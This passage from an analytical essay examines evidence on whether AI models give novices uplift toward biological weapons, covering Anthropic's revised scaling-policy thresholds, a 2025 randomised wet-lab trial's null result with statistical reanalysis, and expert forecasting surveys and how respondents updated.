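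Deloitte also revised the planning trial's rubric between models. Under the new rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53-fold. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the older model's result on the new scale, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in uplift came from the model or the scoring. Anyone who replaces a test can do the same by running the previous model on the new test.

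Later tests moved from novices towards trained biologists. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 listed a virology uplift trial aimed at the ASL-4 threshold, along with testing by CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI. In that trial, people with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written task with the model as with the internet alone. In February 2026 Anthropic added an uplift trial in creative biology to its card for Claude Opus 4.6. The fall from 2.53-fold to 1.97-fold isn't fair evidence that AI had become less helpful, because these trials were designed for a different question from the one about undergraduates, and experts start from a higher score and have less room to improve.

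Over the same period, Anthropic's conclusion about novices gradually became firmer. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. By the spring of 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company thought a model had probably crossed it. In June it treated its newest model as having reached this threshold, which it now calls CB-1 and which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic never announced a single result that settled the question, so there was never a point when skeptics had to accept that a model had crossed the threshold or when proponents could have been shown wrong.

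When Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy, it acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, or that it was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial but considered the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. The company had hoped that thresholds would create agreement, and it conceded that they mostly had not.

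### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and was in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. The policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it. For new kinds of weapons, it recommends stronger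 protection against theft and misuse, but commits only to extending safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued with weaker protections, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It added that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible without government help, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

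The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. That counts in its favour, because it revised the promise before it would have had to keep it, though by then it could also see that its models were approaching the thresholds.

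Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy keeps some commitments to delay. Anthropic will delay development or deployment if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so no biological result can trigger them on its own. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

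By dropping the pledge, Anthropic changed what it had promised to do if a model proved dangerous, but not what evidence would show the danger, so this was not goalpost shifting in the strict sense. The change may even make its risk assessments more honest, since a company that doesn't have to stop has less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. But outsiders can also infer less from its decision to release a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic was claiming with each release that it had kept the risk acceptable in absolute terms. Under the new one, it may release a model partly because other companies' models already impose similar risks, provided that it explains this and that its board and the trust that helps govern it approve.

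### A threshold rewritten two weeks before a result

Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. The 2025 threshold it replaced concerned substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic considered Opus 4 far below it. The company redefined the threshold in version 3.0 and changed it again in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
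|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model must do | Significantly help them | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

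Two weeks later Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, versions of the same model with different safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that card, the company judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

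That last phrase is very close to the February definition, which required a model to be able to significantly help threat actors. If Anthropic had kept the February wording, it would have struggled to deny that Mythos 5 met that part of the definition. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the threshold, because the February definition also required weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic didn't specify in its statement about well-resourced actors how much damage they could do.

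Anthropic therefore lowered the amount of harm required but raised the amount of help a model must provide, from assisting a team to replacing a scarce expert. In the policy's changelog, it explains only that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

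"Clarification" seems too mild. A good research assistant can significantly help a team of experts without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so a model could easily meet the first requirement and fail the second. On the other hand, the February wording was poor. Almost any useful scientific tool significantly helps experts, and a company can't use a threshold that every good model crosses to decide when to do something new. Anthropic might well have made the same change if Mythos 5 had been weak at biology.

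The timing makes it hard to be very confident in this. A company usually tests a model for weeks before releasing it, so Anthropic may already have had results on Mythos 5 when it rewrote the threshold. The changelog doesn't show whether it did. Of all the revisions since 2023, this one looks most like a moved goalpost, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Anthropic could have removed most of the suspicion by judging Mythos 5 against both definitions and publishing both results.

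The judgement about CB-2 may also have made less practical difference than one would expect from the argument over it. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, its own plan would have required it to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. It was already restricting the public version. In September 2026 it released the successor in the same way, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards that stop the generally available version, Fable 5.1, from performing certain high-risk biology tasks.

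## The wet-lab trial of 2025 and what its null result could show

When Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, nobody had published a large test of whether a chatbot helps beginners get an experiment to work. Such a trial began a month later in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that participants with AI did slightly worse on the main measure than those with only the internet.

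### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people from around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked by themselves in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

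The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers. For the internet group, Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group later admitted using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

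The trial had five tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main measure was whether a participant completed cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together represent the essential steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

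The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. Participants used code names, and two coordinators who had no part in designing or analysing the trial collected and shuffled the samples. Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly before it began. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but before the researchers learned who was in which group.

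The design draws a good deal on a trial that Righetti, one of the study's two senior authors, had imagined in 2024. But he had wanted people to build a virus from start to finish in something like a garage lab. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and did the tasks separately. Completing all three core tasks therefore didn't show that a participant could do the whole project alone.

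### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The table compares the results with the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

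| Task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, which means a lead at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and that difference was significant.

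Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group had a statistically significant lead in cell culture, 79.7% to 62.5% (P = 0.025). Quoting this figure alone means choosing the most favourable of several comparisons. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately, because they considered each a distinct skill. With four independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Leaving out people who stopped coming also weakens the protection of random assignment, since AI may have affected who stayed.

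Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17, presumably because it grouped the steps differently. The count is much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to lead at every later step. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is decent evidence that AI helped people make progress, but it doesn't show that the help would have got them to the end.

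After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For completing the three core tasks together, they estimated a factor of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

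The 1.4-fold figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but it comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues chose after they knew the main result. They say so, and three other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. Still, it is better to treat the figure as a prediction for the next trial than as a finding of this one. The upper limit of 2.62, the same as for the main result, applies to a single task, so gains on several tasks in a row could multiply to more than that.

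### How the participants used AI

A null result counts against AI only if the participants really used it. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most clearly tried. But use varied greatly, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. If poor use explained the result, the heaviest users should have done best. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between success and either the amount of use or the number of images. Their estimate was imprecise, though, and struggling participants may have asked more questions.

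Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Some of the disappointment arose in cloning, where participants needed a model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got this wrong. Joe Torres, the other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

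More than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' argument that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills quickly.

### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people in each group. Specialists and forecasters surveyed for a companion study also expected far more people to finish than did.

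Most of the error came from the harder tasks. The assumed success rate for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right, but the trial's designers had expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning, and only 18% did. They had also expected AI to help most with cloning, raising the success rate by 27 percentage points, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so starting from the internet group's 6.6% success rate, an odds ratio of 2 means a rate of about 12%, and an odds ratio of 3 means about 17%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have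 failed to detect it.

The nine successes also seem to have come from a small set of unusually able people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only 2% to 3% of each group would have completed all three tasks, but 5% to 7% did. Random assignment balances the number of unusually able people between groups on average, but with so few of them, one group could easily have had two or three more.

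### What the counts are worth as evidence

The phrase "no significant difference" leaves out some of the information in the trial. A likelihood ratio calculated from the actual counts measures the evidence better. It is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another.

Let *i* be the true success rate with the internet and *a* the true rate with AI. The probability of 5 successes and 71 failures in one group, and 4 successes and 73 failures in the other, is proportional to

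*i*⁵ (1 − *i*)⁷¹ × *a*⁴ (1 − *a*)⁷³.

The claim that AI doubles the success rate means that *a* = 2*i*, but it doesn't say what *i* is. The fair approach is to give each hypothesis the value of *i* that makes the data most probable. If AI has no effect, the best value for both groups is simply 9/153, or 5.9%. For a doubling, setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

9/*i* = 71/(1 − *i*) + 146/(1 − 2*i*),

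which simplifies to 306*i*² − 244*i* + 9 = 0. The solution is *i* ≈ 3.9%, so *a* ≈ 7.8%. For a tripling, the same steps lead to 459*i*² − 326*i* + 9 = 0, with *i* ≈ 2.9% and *a* ≈ 8.6%. The planned rates need no fitting, because Hong and colleagues had specified both.

| Hypothesis | Rate with internet | Rate with AI | Value of the formula | Ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5.9% | 5.9% | 13.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
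| AI doubles success | 3.9% | 7.8% | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| AI triples success | 2.9% | 8.6% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.2 |
| Planned rates | 18.8% | 40.4% | 9.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | About 15 trillion |

A likelihood ratio of 2.6 in favor of no effect over a doubling is modest evidence. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 28%, and someone who was 90% sure of a doubling should still be about 78% sure. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, and would lower a 50% chance to about 12%. These figures are also sensitive to small changes in the results. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio against a doubling would have been only 1.4.

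The internet group's 6.6% success rate is based on five people who succeeded, so the true rate without AI could easily be 4% or 10%. A skeptic who treated 6.6% as exact would overstate the evidence against a doubling. A doubling would then mean 13.2%, and the ratio against it would rise to about 13.

The enormous ratio against the planned rates also needs careful interpretation, because the plan rested on two separate mistaken assumptions, that the tasks were much easier than they were and that AI would add 21.6 percentage points. The data count heavily against the second even without the first. With the internet group's rate set to whatever value fits best, they still favour no effect over a gain of 21.6 points by more than 100,000 to 1.

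As a risk ratio, however, the planned effect was only 40.4/18.8, or about 2.15. If we keep that ratio and fit the baseline to the data, the data favour no effect by only 3 to 1. So a skeptic counting percentage points can correctly say that the trial refuted the large effect its designers had planned for, while a proponent using the ratio can correctly say that it left a doubling open.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work. This is right if "substantially" refers to percentage points, but the evidence does not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. According to METR, the trial also helped to establish how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. This is probably the trial's most durable result, since new models won't change the internet group's success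 rate.

The trial also bears on Amodei's 2023 forecast, because it began just before the earliest date by which he thought AI might fill in "all the missing pieces". The models of that summer didn't do so for these novices. But his forecast ran for another year, and the trial can't show whether he was right about the models of 2026.

### Criteria changed before unblinding

Hong and colleagues changed several of their rules along the way:

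- On the second day, they added an easier standard in pipetting that let participants move on to other tasks, because few were meeting the original one.
- Before anyone had submitted a cloning sample, they lowered the quantity required for that task's intermediate milestone.
- After the laboratory work had ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure.
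- They replaced the statistical test they had registered with one better suited to very small numbers of successes.

The third change is the most serious, because virus production was part of the main measure and the samples already existed when the change was made. Hong and colleagues explain that the original figure was unrealistic because they could give participants only small volumes of material. They set the new figure to match what their own staff achieved.

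The researchers made all these changes before unblinding, so they couldn't know whether a lower threshold would add successes to the AI group or to the internet group. They could see that few people were succeeding overall and had an obvious reason to want more successes, but they had no way to favour either conclusion.

Unlike Anthropic with its CB-2 threshold, Hong and colleagues make clear that they changed their criteria before they knew the results by group, so the charge of goalpost shifting is hard to sustain. After unblinding, they could have chosen a threshold to get the result they wanted. Five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so a threshold that admitted three more people from only one group would have changed how people read the trial. A researcher who can see the groups can try several thresholds and find a good scientific reason for the most convenient one,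 perhaps without noticing what she is doing. Reporting the result under both the old and new thresholds would answer any remaining doubt.

### A forerunner and the wait for a repeat

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, had already run a similar, very small trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes this pilot, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day exercise with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the AI group finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the others. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about 26% of the time.

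The researchers acknowledged that they had too few participants for a significant result. They also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Their final count for the internet group is unclear, because they report one success on the first attempt and one more on the second but give the total as three of five. According to a figure caption reproduced in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), the AI group had one more finisher, which would fit a final count of four to three.

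The pilot is more useful for its lessons about method. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with visual and audio input repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers also recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since AI has little room to help otherwise. Active Site's core tasks met that requirement, but almost nobody could complete them with AI either. A good task has to be very hard without AI but feasible with it, and researchers can't be sure they have chosen one until they know how much AI helps.

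The Los Alamos researchers went further and argued that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for such studies, which should aim for detailed description instead. Description is valuable, and the step-by-step records are among the most informative parts of Active Site's trial. But if a study has no main measure fixed in advance, each side in this dispute will surely pick out the observations that suit it.

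Active Site has promised to repeat its trial, and METR wants one run about every six months. No results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to have been reported. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find larger uplift from newer models.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, based on its own laboratory studies, that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But Transformer gives no success rate for novices without one, and in Active Site's trial some novices succeeded at every task without AI. The institute did make a comparison for written work, and found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Together with Active Site's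 result, this suggests that AI helps people much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. If the internet group's success rate stays at 6.6%, a repeat of the same size would have a better than 80% chance of detecting such a gain, by the usual approximation. It would probably still miss a doubling of the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, Active Site would need either about 250 people in each group or a preregistered main measure on which more people can score, such as the number of steps completed.

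## Forecasts registered before the results, and how the forecasters updated

The trial's result surprised many specialists, who had written down beforehand what they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and studies their accuracy, has run two surveys on AI and biological risk. The respondents were biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In each survey, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe and then said what they would believe if a particular result came in. Apart from the companies' thresholds, these answers are the clearest commitments anyone in the dispute has made about how they would respond to evidence.

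### A fivefold rise if models matched the virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its first survey between December 2024 and February 2025, with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, according to TIME. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute then asked for a new estimate under each of 13 capabilities that AI might have by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

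These two figures can satisfy the expected-belief rule only if the forecaster thought the score unlikely. If she had given it a 20% chance, that case would have contributed 0.2 × 1.5%, or 0.3%, which is her entire overall estimate, leaving no risk if AI fell short. At a 5% chance, the risk if AI fell short would be a more sensible 0.24%. Most participants did think the score unlikely so soon, as they didn't expect it until after 2030.

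In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio published its results for the VCT, and the institute, working with SecureBio, found that o3 could already match the top team. The survey's participants hadn't known that SecureBio was testing models for this ability. In July, TIME ran the story under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*.

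The experts had said what they would believe in a hypothetical case, which is not quite a prediction. Other people then pointed out that the case was real. Inferring the experts' actual view from their answers is fair if they still stood by them, but nobody had checked whether they did.

Part of the increase to 1.5% also comes from AI abilities other than virology, so the figure doesn't measure how much danger a virology score adds by itself. Someone told to suppose that AI will beat the best virologists by early 2026 will also suppose that AI is improving faster than she had thought and will be able to do much else by 2028.

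Another answer gives reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for the VCT score. With only 46 experts, the small difference may be noise, but the influenza figure should have been much higher, because that development would be far more alarming than a high mark on a written test. The experts seem to have meant something like "several times worse" in both cases.

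The forecasters were also fairly optimistic about precautions. In the influenza scenario, their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies prevented jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and that the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

### Whether the experts moved when the score came in

TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same 46 experts again to find out whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would. No follow-up appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether they did.

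The institute's second survey offers an indirect check. It began no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after the VCT results came out, and covered 77 people from much the same professions. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. This event is slightly broader than the one in the first survey, so the estimates should have been slightly higher, but the median was again 0.3%. At least three-quarters of the respondents gave 1% or less.

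If the earlier experts had correctly predicted how their field would react to the VCT score, the later median should have been nearer 1.5%. A proponent could call this a moved goalpost, since experts named a result that would alarm them and the field then carried on as before. But the two groups may not have been the same people, and 30 of the 77 respondents were superforecasters. Some respondents may also have taken into account the safeguards AI companies introduced that summer, though American law still didn't require DNA companies to screen orders.

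A weaker excuse would be that the VCT must have been easier than everyone thought because models passed it so early. The institute had told the experts to suppose an early pass, so their answers should already have allowed for this. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds. In any case, it would be a mistake to quote 1.5% as what experts now believe.

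### What 77 people expected from the trial

The second survey concerned Active Site's trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of novices in each of the trial's groups who would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the rates the trial's designers had assumed and the rates they observed. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

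| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Every group overestimated how well novices would do, and all expected AI to help. As a whole, the respondents' forecasts were still closer to the results than those of the trial's designers, who had consulted experts and done pilot testing.

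Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists made the worst forecasts, which is certainly true for the success rates. The median virologist expected 30% of people with almost no laboratory experience to complete all three tasks with only the internet, more than four times the real figure. Perhaps virologists overestimated because they are used to beginners who have someone to teach them.

The virologists expected the smallest proportional gain from AI. The ratio of their median forecasts, 1.3, is nearer to the observed 0.8 than any other group's, and almost identical to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated after combining all the tasks. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals expected. Still, anyone who uses the survey to argue that virologists misjudge AI should explain why the success rates matter more than the uplift.

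The differences between the groups are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues tested several, and none was statistically significant. They then drew many new samples from the same participants to see whether the order of the groups would hold. It held in more than 75% of those samples, which they take as a sign that the order is robust. That seems generous, since the order may have changed in up to a quarter of them.

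Hong and colleagues add that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies. If so, some of the surprise had nothing to do with AI, and forecasters would probably also have overestimated how much a printed manual would help.

### What they believed afterwards

Three months later, the institute told the respondents the result and repeated the survey. Sixty-five of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This fits the METR account, in which Righetti wrote that the trial led several people to revise their estimates "somewhat downwards", although most respondents did not lower theirs.

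The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not be the only reason they changed their estimates. The lowest quarter of the forecasts started at 0.005% or less, and a forecaster in that group might have raised her estimate simply because she learned that the median was 0.3%. So the nine who raised their estimates did not necessarily misread the trial.

Peer influence doesn't easily explain the overall fall, though. If people had merely drifted toward the median, about as many should have gone up as down, since about half start on each side of it. Of the 35 people who changed their minds, 26 went down and 9 went up. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 26 going down would have been about 3 in 1,000. Most of the downward movement was probably a response to the trial.

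The dropouts make the size of the fall harder to judge. Parry and colleagues give 0.3% as the starting median for all 77 respondents, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2%, and that 0.3% was the starting median of only the 65 who returned. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 dropouts changed the median by as much as the result did.

Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had forecast the trial most accurately, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Six of the 15 lowered their risk estimate, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The accurate group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than in the full sample. If people had moved because the result surprised them, this group should have moved the least. With 15 people this could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the worst forecasters learned the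 most.

### Comparing the update with the stated conditionals

Active Site wanted the respondents to commit in advance to how different results would change their view of the risk. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with the same design but newer models. The table shows their median risk estimates for three imagined results, and the estimate they gave after learning the real one.

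| Result | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Imagined: 5% succeed | 0.3% |
| Imagined: 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Imagined: 50% succeed | 1.3% |
| Real, 2025: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 0.2% |

The actual result was closest to the first of the hypothetical results. Respondents who followed their own conditional forecast would have ended at about 0.3%, and they ended a little below that. On these figures, their small update was consistent with what they had said, not a refusal to accept a result that went against their expectations.

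Their starting estimate fits less well. The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, which corresponds on this scale to a risk of roughly 0.7%. Someone who thought the three imagined results equally likely should have started at about 0.8%, the average of the three estimates. The median respondent started at 0.3%, as if already expecting the lowest result. If respondents made a mistake, it was probably that they didn't build their expectations about the trial into their first estimate of the risk. If they had, the same result would have lowered their estimate by more than half.

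This comparison has limits. Parry and colleagues don't always make clear whether a conditional estimate comes from the survey before the result or the one after it, and an estimate given afterwards can't show whether someone kept to an earlier commitment. The imagined trials also used 2026 models, which are more relevant to an outbreak in 2028. And a group's medians can look consistent even when its members are not. Some of the 30 people who didn't change their forecasts may have said beforehand that a low result wouldn't change them, while others may have ignored a result they had promised to take seriously. A reader would need to compare each person's conditional estimate with their later one to tell the two groups apart.

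The fall also could not have been very large, because the respondents were estimating the risk of any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident. The trial provides no evidence about accidents and little about states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a respondent's 0.3% consisted of 0.2% for accidents, states and trained scientists and 0.1% for novices using AI. If she concluded from the trial that such novices posed no danger, her estimate would fall to 0.2%, as the median did. A skeptic who complains that the experts barely changed their forecasts has to show that novices made up much of the original estimates.

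The respondents changed their forecasts more on the question closest to the trial. Most of them thought that success at Active Site's tasks would correlate with success at constructing an influenza virus, and after the result they cut their forecasts of novices' ability to construct one by notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. This is what one would expect from people who took the laboratory evidence seriously but thought that an outbreak also depends on many other things.

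### What a ten-point gain would mean

In his 2024 essay, Righetti described a trial that ought to convince people, but did not say how much better the AI group would have to do. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) supposed that a randomised trial found that AI raised the share of science and technology graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He also supposed that AI helped people write attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. The yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, unless someone took further precautions.

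He reached these figures by multiplying estimates of how many people have a given education, how many of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. These estimates are all very uncertain, and his 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it.

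Righetti's estimate of the risk rises almost sevenfold for a gain of 10 percentage points, while the institute's panel only a little more than doubled its estimate for a gain of 20. The two estimates may still be compatible. He assumed that about 1% of graduates could make such a virus without AI, so 10 more points would multiply the success rate by eleven. On Active Site's tasks, where 6.6% succeeded without AI, the same 10 points would multiply it by only 2.5. He also added help with planning, and left out accidents and state programmes, which the panel included and which make its proportional increase smaller.

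A future trial on Active Site's tasks could therefore find a 10-point gain without meeting Righetti's condition. The virus in the trial already run on them is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, as Active Site notes, and participants did the tasks separately. Citing such a result as proof that his threshold has been crossed would substitute an easier test for the one he named.

The 2025 trial fell far short of a 10-point gain, so Righetti had not committed in his report to raising his estimate after such a result. He also hadn't said how far a null result should lower it. Writing for METR after the trial, he conceded that it suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. This was a real concession from someone who had spent two years warning about the danger, though he didn't quantify how much lower the risk was.

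### Whom the forecasts bind

The surveys can't show whether the best-known advocates on either side have moved their goalposts, because the institute reports results by group and readers can't match an estimate to Amodei, Hendrycks or Endy. Righetti thanks both Brent and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for discussions or interviews, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone endorsed his findings. The institute also recruited its first group partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, whose members may worry more about the risk than most biologists do.

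The medians also don't show how widely the respondents disagreed. Before the trial's results, the middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the panel included people whose views would fit either side of the dispute. The range was notably narrower in the repeat survey. This may mean that a shared result can bring the two sides closer, but the respondents had also seen one another's estimates, and some with extreme views may have dropped out.

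A year without an outbreak will not show who was right about the risk, since even a 1.5% chance is small. The forecasts about trials are much easier to check.

### Standing forecasts for the next trial

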